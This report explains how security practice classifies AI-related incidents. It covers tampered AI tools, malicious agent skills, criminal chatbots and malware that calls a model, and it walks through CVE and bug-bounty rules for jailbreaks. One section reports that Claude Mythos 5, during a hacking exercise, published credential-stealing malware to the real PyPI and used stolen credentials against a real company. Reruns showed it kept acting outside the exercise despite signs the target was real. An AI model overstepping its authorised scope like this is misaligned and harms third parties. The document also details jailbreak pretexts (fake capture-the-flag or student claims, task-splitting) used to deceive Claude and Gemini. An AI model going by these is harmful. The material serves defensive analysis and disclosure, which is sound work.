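The altered version of Amazon Q fits the definition of malware. It was software, someone had changed it to do unauthorised harm, and the English text was its payload. The syntax error made it fail, but it was still malware. The overly powerful token was a separate finding, a vulnerability in Amazon's build system. Replacing the token did not remove the malicious code from anyone's computer, so Amazon also told customers to delete version 1.84.0.

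The same product had a different problem a few months later. AWS's October bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) covers harmful instructions in a file that the assistant opens while helping a programmer. The assistant could run certain commands without the programmer's confirmation. No one had altered Amazon's product, and the instructions came from outside it. This is a prompt injection, and the remedy is to change how the assistant handles files and commands.

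In July, the text arrived inside an official update, so this was a supply-chain attack. Everyone who installed that version received the instructions, whatever files they worked on. Telling the agent to distrust outside text would probably not have helped, because the instructions came from the product's own code. News reports called both cases prompt injection, so an analyst has to find out how the text reached the agent.

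### Malicious add-ons for agents

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. Users extend it with "skills", small packages built around a text file of instructions, which they mostly get from a public marketplace called ClawHub. VirusTotal is a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2 February 2026) reported that hundreds of the roughly 3,000 skills the service had analysed appeared malicious.

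A single account, hightower6eu, had published 314 of them. One supposedly provided financial data from Yahoo. Its package contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it, but its instructions required the user to download and run another program first. The Windows download was a Trojan. On a Mac, the steps led to Atomic Stealer, a known program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

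VirusTotal concluded that nothing in the package was technically malware and that "the malware is the workflow". That phrase helps explain why file scanners missed the skill, but it doesn't distinguish the skill from the programs it led people to download. Those programs were ordinary malware, and 16 antivirus programs recognised the one for the Mac. The skill was the bait, much like the command in the GGUF Trojan case that users had to run themselves.

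The answer also depends on who follows the instructions. If the user pastes a command into a terminal, the attacker has deceived a person, as criminals have done for decades. If an agent reads the same file and runs the command itself, the text works as a prompt injection delivered in an installed package. Both are supply-chain attacks, because the user obtained the harmful instructions from a marketplace as part of a product.

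*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi Security also found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what looked like one campaign. VirusTotal probably found some of the same skills, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's official tool and was installed nearly 100 times. Installation counts, like download counts for malicious models, don't show how many computers were infected.

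VirusTotal's larger counts come from a language model that reads each skill and summarises what the skill would do. This can catch instructions that an antivirus program misses, but VirusTotal did not publish an error rate, and legitimate skills can also include download instructions. VirusTotal's detailed examination of the Yahoo skill is stronger evidence than the totals.

VirusTotal also separated malicious skills from careless ones, which contained mistakes such as passwords written into the code or commands that ran without proper checks. A careless skill has a vulnerability that its author can correct, but the marketplace has to remove a malicious skill and warn the people who installed it. Anyone who ran the program that the malicious skill pointed to also needs to clean their computer and change their passwords.

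## How should criminal chatbots and malware that uses a model be classed?

Headlines use "malicious AI" for at least four situations. Criminals sell chatbots advertised as refusing nothing. Some malware requests code or commands from a model while it runs. Intruders lie to an ordinary model to get its help breaking into computers. In 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing published malware on the public internet. The table gives the answers to the four questions for each.

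| Question | Chatbot sold for crime | Malware that calls a model | Model deceived by an intruder | Malware published by a model in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act for harm to occur? | The buyer, who must use the output against someone | The attacker, who spreads the program; the victim often only has to open a file | The intruder, who gives the model its tasks | The testers, who start the exercise; then the model and the victims' own software |
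| Whose wishes does it defy? | The victim's, and often those of the company whose model the seller uses | Those of the computer's owner | Those of the model's developer and of the organisations under attack | Those of the computers' owners and of the testers |
| What actually executes? | The model's ordinary arithmetic | The malware, then whatever the model sends back | The model's ordinary arithmetic, then the intruder's tools | The payload, on each computer that installs it |
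| Did someone build the harmful function in on purpose? | The seller adapted the product for crime, usually without training the model | Yes, in the program but not in the model | No | Yes, in the published software but not in the model |

### Chatbots sold for crime

The chatbot WormGPT appeared on criminal forums in 2023. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, an older model with public weights, and many imitators followed. Sellers of such chatbots can remove the refusals from a model with public weights, or they can write a wrapper, an application that passes each buyer's request to another company's hosted model, with a jailbreak if necessary.

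Xanthorox was a wrapper. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini, combined with free open-source tools. Its seller had advertised it as a custom AI that ran on private machines and could write malware and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money), but buyers who paid for privacy were sending their requests to outside companies. Google closed the accounts it found.

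The main victims are the people the buyers attack. Wrappers can also harm others, because a seller needs many API keys, the codes that give software access to a hosted model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in keys stolen from poorly secured AI tools. The keys' owners are left to pay for the criminals' use.

A criminal chatbot's frightening name is weak evidence of what it can do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that many of these services advertised much the same capabilities as conventional criminal tools. Almost every notable one offered help with phishing.

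Criminal chatbots have more in common with penetration-testing tools than with malware. Security professionals use programs such as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike to break into a client's systems with permission and find weaknesses, but criminals use them too. Antivirus products often label such tools separately, for example as "hacktool" or "riskware", because the user may be an authorised tester or an intruder. Google's researchers make a similar comparison for Gemini, saying it gives skilled attackers a helpful framework, as Metasploit and Cobalt Strike do.

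"Attack tool" is therefore a better label than "malware" for a criminal chatbot. A company that finds one on an employee's computer has reason to ask what the employee was doing, but the chatbot has not necessarily harmed the computer. Some supposed criminal chatbots may be bait, in which case the download is malware and the buyer is the victim.

### The legal test of primary purpose

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, has a test for tools like these. It requires countries to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes, if the person intends someone to use it for them. It exempts tools for authorised testing. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime but thought this would be too hard to prove. Countries may opt out of much of the article.

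General-purpose models do not easily meet this test. Gemini is not primarily a tool for crime, even when Xanthorox runs on it, and neither are the open-source programs that Xanthorox combined. A prosecutor would have a better case that the assembled product meets the test. The seller advertised it for malware and phishing, which is evidence of both its main purpose and the seller's intent.

Suppose someone removes the refusals from a public model and posts it as "uncensored", with no mention of crime. Novelists, security researchers and criminals might all download it. The uploader has adapted the model, but the change affects every subject, so it is hard to show that hacking was the main purpose. Usage data might help, but nobody can see what people do with copies on their own computers.

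Article 6 covers tools for breaking into systems, intercepting data, and damaging data or systems, but the treaty deals with computer fraud in a separate article. A chatbot that mainly writes messages to trick people into sending money might therefore fall outside Article 6, while one that writes messages to steal passwords could fall within it. National laws can go further than the treaty, and a seller may also be guilty of helping with a particular buyer's crime.

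### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LAMEHUG that had reached government officials by email. One version was named as if it were an "uncensored" AI generator. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, said the malware showed the user what looked like an image generator while it stole files in the background.

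LAMEHUG contains fixed prompts that ask for Windows commands. It sends them to Qwen2.5-Coder, a public coding model from Alibaba that runs on Hugging Face's servers, and runs whatever commands the model returns. The commands gather information about the computer and copy documents into one folder. LAMEHUG then sends the results to the attackers' server.

The model supplies only text, and LAMEHUG does the rest. The attackers needed no jailbreak because they requested things that a company's own technicians might want, such as a list of running programs. They could have written the commands into the program instead. Getting them from a model may have helped LAMEHUG avoid scanners that look for known commands, but it did not make new kinds of theft possible.

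Google's researchers said this was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in live operations. They attributed it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. CERT-UA made the same link with only "moderate confidence", according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a notice from Ukraine's state cybersecurity agency, SSSCIP.

PROMPTFLUX, which Google found in June 2025, prompted Gemini to rewrite its source code so that antivirus programs would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's computer. Its author had disabled the function that would replace its code. Like the broken version of Amazon Q, PROMPTFLUX is still malware, but it is poor evidence that self-rewriting malware works.

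PROMPTFLUX's request is easier for a model to recognise as harmful because it openly asks for help evading antivirus software. Google says it has strengthened Gemini and its classifiers to refuse such requests. Those changes would not stop HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Gemini for a short program to download and run a file. Ordinary installers also download and run files, and Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in its February 2026 report that the prompt is "not malicious in its own right". The harm comes from the file HONESTCUE downloads. Google thinks one person or a small group was still testing the malware.

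The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a more ambitious case, PROMPTSPY, which gives attackers remote control of an Android phone. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the screen and a goal, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes that would achieve it. The prompt gives Gemini a harmless-sounding role to get past its safeguards, so this malware contains a jailbreak. Strengthening Gemini's safeguards could stop the automated taps, but it would not remove PROMPTSPY from the phone. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on its official store.

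Other malware contains code that a model wrote earlier, but never contacts a model while it runs. For example, LONGSTREAM, which Google's researchers linked to attacks on Ukrainian organisations, contains a lot of harmless code that a model probably wrote to hide the program's purpose. This code checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Once attackers have a program like this, cutting off their access to the model doesn't stop it.

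### PromptLock, a research prototype

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. According to Infosecurity Magazine, PromptLock was a prototype that researchers at New York University had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing, and ESET found it there without knowing who had made it.

The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) carries instructions in English, which a model turns into code on the victim's computer. The program first examines the computer and looks for valuable files. The model then chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the code and a ransom note. If some of the code fails, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again.

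The researchers tested two models with public weights, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. They hid ten sensitive files on each machine. The smaller model identified 63% of these on average and the larger one 69%. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of eight successful runs. Its mistakes could sometimes have made the files impossible to recover, even for a victim who paid.

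The prompts used no special jailbreaking techniques. Each one looked like a legitimate request, and the model never received the whole plan. It still refused occasionally. In one run on the company server, the larger model refused to write code to print the contents of files that might hold personal data. The program skipped that step and encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. A refusal therefore stops an attack only if it blocks a step the attack needs.

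Raz and colleagues began their tests with the program already running on the victim's computer. They did not try to get it there, keep it running after a restart or hide it from security software. Those tasks account for much of the difficulty of ransomware, so the results show that a model can direct the later stages of an attack, but not that it can run a whole criminal campaign.

Sources differ on whether PromptLock counts as malware. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says it was "not actual malware but a research prototype". ESET (2025) accepted that it was a proof of concept but still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. As with proof-of-concept model files, an analyst can record behaviour and purpose separately: "ransomware functions, built for research, no known victims".

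### What defenders can detect

Malware that calls a model is harder to recognise from its file alone, because some of the harmful code does not exist until the program runs. In tests by Raz and colleagues, no two pieces of generated code were the same, even when the prompts were identical. But LAMEHUG and PROMPTFLUX both contain fixed prompts, and PROMPTFLUX also contains an API key, so an analyst can search other files for the same text.

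Behaviour is a better guide, because LAMEHUG has to list the computer's details and copy documents whatever wording the model chooses. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends looking for a chain of such commands and for files collecting in a particular folder. A test on a computer with no internet connection may miss this behaviour, because LAMEHUG would receive no commands to carry out.

Raz and colleagues reported that their prototype left few of the usual traces of ransomware, such as rapid rewriting of large amounts of data, and attributed this to the model choosing only valuable files. But the prototype encrypted only nine files in the run they examined, which would cause little disk activity with any program. An attack on thousands of files might be much easier to notice. Among other measures, they recommend placing decoy files that nobody has a reason to open and restricting which programs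 can contact AI services.

The company that hosts the model can see the prompts and cancel the attacker's key. This gives defenders an advantage they don't have against ordinary malware, but it may be temporary. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new key, and the New York prototype can use a model on the attackers' own machine. QUIETVAULT, a password stealer that Google Threat Intelligence Group saw in real attacks, uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets.

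### An ordinary model deceived into helping an intruder

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The intruders claimed to work for a security company running authorised tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

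Google has described similar deception on a smaller scale. One group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into, and Gemini refused to give details. The group then said it was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players break into prepared systems to find hidden text. Gemini answered, and the group used the same excuse for many later requests. An Iranian group pretended to be students writing a university project.

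These are jailbreaks under Maple and colleagues' definition, because the intruders chose their words to get past safeguards. But they deceived the model with false facts rather than odd phrasing. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that the same questions from a real contestant would be harmless. A classifier that reads only the prompt may be unable to tell the two apart. A provider can look at other evidence, such as who owns the account and which systems they are attacking. The Iranian group revealed its server's address and an encryption key when it asked Gemini to fix a script containing them, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

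When an intruder uses a developer's AI model to carry out an attack, the victims face an ordinary intrusion, with no AI model on their computers to find or delete. The model is not malware, and its developer never meant it to attack anyone. The attack is not a prompt injection either, because the attacker is the model's user. The developer can close the intruder's account, but that does not remove any malware the intruder has left behind.

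### The malware that Claude Mythos 5 published

Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to break into a fictional company. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup left the connection open.

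Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's employees to install a certain Python package, a bundle of reusable code. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their packages. Mythos 5 created an account there and published a package under that name, hiding code in it to steal passwords and other credentials from computers that installed it. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the credentials it obtained there to get into that company's database.

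Anthropic later said it believed that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check for malware. These companies had chosen to run unknown code but had not agreed to let anyone use their credentials.

The package was malware because anyone who installed it would unknowingly run code designed to steal their credentials, whatever its author thought about the target. This classification could be disputed because NIST's usual definition requires harmful intent, and no person intended to attack a real company. But the same package would have been just as dangerous to install if a human contestant had uploaded it, wrongly thinking that PyPI was part of the game. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, so its removal did not depend on whether a model can have intentions.

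Mythos 5 itself was not malware, because nobody had built it to attack PyPI and running it for another task would not install the package. Removing the package from PyPI protected people who might have downloaded it later, but it did not change how Mythos 5 would behave in another exercise. Deleting Mythos 5 would not have removed the package or made the stolen credentials useless.

Nobody needed a jailbreak either, because the exercise asked for an attack and there was no refusal to get past. Anthropic had also deliberately left off the classifiers that normally block such activity, although Mythos 5 still had its safety training. Unlike the intruders who deceived Gemini by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 really was in one, but it attacked systems outside the exercise.

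A model can also cause harm without malware. In another exercise with the same setup problem, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. It reached a database through weak passwords and similar flaws, and published no software. An analyst would record this as unauthorised access.

### A faulty test or a faulty model?

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models had been told that they were offline. It later put more blame on Mythos 5. Early in the exercise, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack, but it then concluded that the internet around it was simulated.

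To test that conclusion, Anthropic's researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the exercise one piece at a time. The copies rated 79% of it as probably coming from real systems. During the exercise, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

They also reran parts of the exercise with changes. When they added stronger evidence of a real network just before Mythos 5 chose its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. An explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

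These reruns could not reproduce the original conditions exactly, and Anthropic was investigating its own model, though METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate too. Still, the results suggest that correcting the prompt would not have been enough. A reminder to attack only the named systems made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

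The open internet connection was a vulnerability under the NIST definitions that include weaknesses triggered by accident, and the testers could fix it by closing the connection. Mythos 5's tendency to continue is harder to classify because no attacker exploited it, so the broader term that Longpre and colleagues prefer, "flaw", fits better. Fixing it requires further training, and Anthropic reports only partial success so far. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

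## How do vulnerability databases and bug bounties record the two?

The package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI was malware, but it could not receive a CVE identifier under the CVE Program's rules. A shared identifier lets developers, customers and security teams know that they are discussing the same weakness. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many are software companies that cover their own products. They must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0 of which took effect on 25 August 2026.

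### CVE rules on malware

Rule 4.1.7 in that version reads: "General purpose deliberately malicious code MUST NOT be determined to be a Vulnerability." In the 2024 version, which Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) quotes, the same sentence was rule 4.1.8. Rule 4.1.8 is now an exception, so what a citation of "rule 4.1.8" refers to depends on the version.

The ban fits the programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit. A keylogger that steals passwords is working as its author intended, so the theft isn't a weakness in the product. A CVE record must also name an affected product and should list the versions that fix the problem. Nobody will release a fixed version of the keylogger, and its victims need to remove it.

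The exception, now rule 4.1.8, covers products that someone has "modified to become malicious", for example by adding a backdoor. A numbering authority may treat such a modification as a vulnerability but does not have to.

The best-known example is XZ Utils, a set of free data-compression tools used in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer, then hid a backdoor in releases 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 in early 2024. On some systems, it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins had become slightly slower. It is recorded as CVE-2024-3094.

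The XZ backdoor was as deliberate as any keylogger, but it came inside a product people already used. Those users needed to know which releases contained it so they could go back to an earlier one, and a CVE record is well suited to listing affected releases.

The attackers who made the fake Privacy Filter page on Hugging Face used OpenAI's name but did not alter its model, so users of the real model had nothing to fix. The table applies the rules to this and other cases.

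| Finding | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The password stealer behind the fake Privacy Filter page | No | It is malicious code, and nobody altered an existing product |
| The flaw that let a Keras file run code | CVE-2025-1550 | It is a weakness in a product |
| Version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer | CVE-2025-8217 | An attacker altered an existing product |
| The bank's backdoored coding model | Optional | An attacker altered an existing model, but released it as a separate version |

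Malware can also have vulnerabilities. In August 2020, news that researchers had secretly distributed a "vaccine" against the Emotet malware led members of the CVE Board, which runs the programme, to discuss whether such vulnerabilities should get CVE IDs. According to the emails in the CVE Program's *CVE IDs for malware* (2020), Art Manion did not want the programme to judge which software is malicious, because "one person's lawful intercept software is someone else's malware". Pascal Meunier added that a major corporation had once forced "malware" onto its customers' computers, and that the public would need to know about any vulnerability it created. Others saw little demand for such records.

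The board never voted on the question. The current ban covers malicious code and does not mention weaknesses inside it. A keylogger is therefore not a vulnerability, but a bug in the keylogger that let strangers read the passwords it had collected might be one.

### Identifiers for malicious packages

Malicious packages have separate records. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, keeps a public collection of reports on them, with identifiers that begin with "MAL". The collection covers packages like the one Mythos 5 published.

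GitHub, a site where programmers share code, publishes advisories on both vulnerabilities and malware. Both kinds have identifiers that begin with "GHSA", so readers have to check the advisory's type to tell them apart. The usual advice is to update a vulnerable package, but to remove a malicious one and replace any passwords or keys that were on the computer.

A company that checks its software only against the CVE list will miss most malicious packages. Checking the package records too would help, but a harmful model file may appear in neither, and the only warning might come from an antivirus program or the site that hosts the file.

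### Could a jailbreak get a CVE identifier?

The CVE rules do not mention jailbreaks, but rule 4.2.3 bars a numbering authority from refusing an identifier solely because a product uses AI.

One possible reason is rule 4.1.2, under which a problem with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The rule's examples of an impact are an attacker gaining access, a system becoming less available, and "another violation of security policy". A plain jailbreak causes neither of the first two. It causes the third if the safeguard counts as part of a security policy, and the wider field is divided on that question.

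Rule 4.1.6 gives a more specific reason. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rule clearly covers a malicious file that gets past an antivirus scanner, and probably a prompt that gets past a classifier. It is less clear whether the rule covers a prompt that gets past refusal training, because that training changes what the model writes as well as how it recognises harmful requests.

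*No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, summarises the early conclusions of the CVE programme's working group on AI. The group suggested that prompt injections which only get past detection should generally not receive identifiers, while those that expose personal data can. EchoLeak clearly qualifies for one.

Other rules support assigning identifiers to jailbreaks. A numbering authority that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should assign one (rule 4.4.3). Changes in technology or public attitudes can also turn something into a vulnerability (rule 4.1.13). The rules cite programs that send data without encryption, which people once accepted but now often consider insecure. Attitudes to harmful output from models might change in the same way.

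The company that makes a product normally gets the first chance to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the problem is already public and the company declines, does not reply within 72 hours or has announced in advance that it will not assign an identifier, a more senior body in the programme must decide. A developer's refusal to treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability is therefore not necessarily final.

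### CERT/CC's record of two jailbreaks

In April 2025, CERT/CC published an entry on two jailbreaks, VU#667211, in its database of vulnerability notes. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one jailbreak used a fictional scenario and the other framed the request indirectly. The first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness.

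CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own", but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing or malware, and that their success on so many services increased the risk.

DeepSeek called the example it received a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability". The example apparently showed DeepSeek's system prompt and internal settings, but DeepSeek said the model had made these up and nothing confidential had leaked. If so, the example did not breach confidentiality, but it could still show that the jailbreak worked. DeepSeek did not deny this, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

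The entry gives DeepSeek's status as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although its description includes DeepSeek among the services on which the jailbreak worked. A customer who read only the status could easily think that DeepSeek's model had resisted the attack, when the company had only disputed what to call it.

Six other companies have the status "Unknown". CERT/CC wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but the entry includes only DeepSeek's statement. The entry has no CVE identifier, so software that tracks only CVE identifiers would not find it. The entry still gave the companies and the public a shared reference for a problem that affected many products, but did not settle whether a jailbreak is strictly a vulnerability.

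### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models and software for running them, argued in September 2025 that CVE identifiers should generally go to the software around a model. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* divides most proposed CVEs for models into flaws in applications or loading software, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and "statistical behaviors" such as memorising training data. On this view, developers should deal with a model's behaviour through the design of the application rather than through CVEs.

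NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should have a CVE:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. It compares a model to a database. In blind SQL injection, an attacker sends an application carefully written queries and gradually works out what its database contains. The database answers the queries as designed, and the fault lies with the application that let the attacker send them. Likewise, NVIDIA says, a jailbroken model calculates its answer as trained, and the application has failed to detect or limit the harmful request.

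The answer to the first question depends heavily on what "intended function" means. If a model's function is to calculate an output from its weights, it never fails, but by that standard a program whose author forgot the password check never fails either, since the computer follows its instructions. If the intended function includes refusing certain requests, a jailbroken model has failed, although someone would still have to show that the failure violated a security property.

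The comparison with databases also has limits. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping a user's text separate from the database command, but they have no equally reliable way to keep it separate from the instructions in a model's prompt. Also, someone who runs a model with public weights at home may have no application that screens requests.

NVIDIA's second question is more persuasive, because jailbreaks often work on many models, and an identifier that just means "this model can be jailbroken" would help nobody. But the CVE programme sometimes gives one identifier to a weakness shared by many products. For example, Semgrep cites CVE-2023-44487, which covers a weakness in HTTP/2, a web standard used in many companies' products. A jailbreak that works across services could in principle be recorded the same way.

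NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately backdoored weights. A CVE might help users in these cases because the altered weights are a specific file that they can identify and stop using. Even so, NVIDIA often prefers to rely on checks of where data and models came from. Rule 4.1.8 likewise allows, but does not require, an identifier for a maliciously modified product. The exception would cover the bank's coding model if its backdoor became public. It would be harder to apply to DeepSeek's R1, because CrowdStrike found no evidence that anyone had intended the insecure code.

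### What existing AI records describe

Most existing records are consistent with NVIDIA's view. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw in GitLab, a service for managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private discussion. The record lists the affected versions of GitLab and does not attribute the flaw to a particular model. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass the request for a person's permission and run code on the agent's computer. The remedy is to install version 0.8.5 or later.

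Both flaws fall under CWE-1427, which covers applications that do not properly handle text before putting it in a model's prompt. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, while CVE identifies particular cases. A jailbreaking technique could therefore appear in a list of weaknesses even if no single jailbreak received a CVE.

CVEs listed under a model's name can include flaws in the products built on it. In *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, the security company Expel reports tracking 50 CVEs "associated with Claude". Updating Claude Code, Anthropic's coding application, fixes each of the top three. Because these flaws are in Anthropic's software, they are little evidence of how easily someone could jailbreak the model itself.

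In October 2025, the CVE programme's AI working group presented a draft guide on when AI products should receive identifiers. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the draft focused on prompt injection and on flaws in loading model files, and the group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than models. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* objects that the CVE system leaves out attacks such as model poisoning, and argues for a way to share information about them. This gap is real, although Palo Alto Networks sells security products and could benefit from wider reporting.

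### Reporting every kind of flaw

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, accepts reports of jailbreaks without requiring anyone to call them vulnerabilities. Its definition of a "flaw" closely follows part of the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, except that the violated policy doesn't have to be about security. The definition therefore covers a chatbot that writes a keylogger for a persistent user.

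The project builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to pass reports between companies. Longpre and colleagues argue that current arrangements discourage reporting because researchers often don't know where to send a report, and may have to fill in eight different forms for a jailbreak that affects eight companies. In their survey, the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. Some researchers post jailbreaks on social media instead.

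FLARE-AI has six required fields. The reporter is first asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse images, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. The system produces a report in a standard format, which the reporter can send to several developers, databases and coordinators at once.

Those questions do not separate jailbreaks from malware. Someone with bad intentions could use a jailbreak, a flaw in Keras or a planted backdoor, so the answer would be yes for all three. The reporter has to make the distinction later in the form, when describing and classifying the flaw. The analyst may still have to work out whether anyone added the harmful behaviour on purpose.

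Longpre and colleagues improved their reporting form by consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations and having some security researchers try early versions with real flaws they had found. They have not yet tested whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also acknowledge that collecting details of unfixed flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is partly why the system does not store reports centrally.

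NVIDIA's objection to issuing CVE identifiers for ordinary model behaviour conflicts with FLARE-AI less than it might seem to, because FLARE-AI is mainly a way to tell the right people about a problem. A developer could accept a jailbreak report and improve its model without anyone adding an entry to the CVE list. However, a private report would not warn other companies that use the model, so the developer or a coordinator would still need a way to tell them.

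### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 AI vendors they studied had one, while 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The data end in August 2025, so most of these policies date from before agents became common.

The finding that jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time is based on only eleven policies, three that accepted them and eight that excluded them. The table compares this rate with those for other types of flaw.

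| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors usually accept a report that an outsider can reach other people's data, and they are more reluctant when the report is about what a model wrote for its own user. This pattern is clear, although the numbers are too small for precise comparisons.

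Most vendors say nothing about AI flaws, but that does not always mean they refuse reports of them. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had no rules on AI vulnerabilities but still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Only seven vendors explicitly refused all reports about AI.

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks give different reasons. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", so it doesn't threaten other users of the service. This limit is reasonable for a programme meant to protect accounts and data, but it doesn't cover harm to people who never use the service, such as the victim of a keylogger that a chatbot wrote.

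Other reasons are practical. Google also said preventing jailbreaks completely might be impossible, OpenAI said such problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce consistently. The CVE rules, by contrast, recommend assigning an identifier whether or not a fix exists.

### Rules at four large developers

OpenAI assigns CVE identifiers for its own products. Although it calls jailbreaks and hallucinations "model safety vulnerabilities", its vulnerability policy of 20 November 2025 excludes these and other problems of the same kind, and directs people to report them through separate channels (OpenAI, 2025).

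OpenAI also generally assigns CVE identifiers only for software that it distributes to users, not for problems on its own servers, so a flaw like ShadowLeak, which sent data from OpenAI's servers to an attacker, would usually not receive one. Customers may have less use for a record of such a flaw because OpenAI can repair its servers without them installing anything. But the CVE programme has a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, and Microsoft's EchoLeak flaw received an identifier. A low count of CVEs for ChatGPT would therefore be weak evidence that it is secure.

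Google divides reports by type. According to Longpre and colleagues, it defines four categories of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its AI bounty and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Piao and colleagues describe another Google programme for "abuse" risks, where someone uses a product's normal features to cause harm. Google says it handles these risks separately because they are "often inherent to product features". A jailbreak report that Google's security programme rejects may still qualify for another programme.

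Microsoft changed its published rules on AI flaws more often than any other vendor Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust rewards. It has a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws, which covers inputs that reliably make a model give a highly unexpected answer. The table gives researchers a better idea of how Microsoft will judge a report than a list of accepted flaws alone would.

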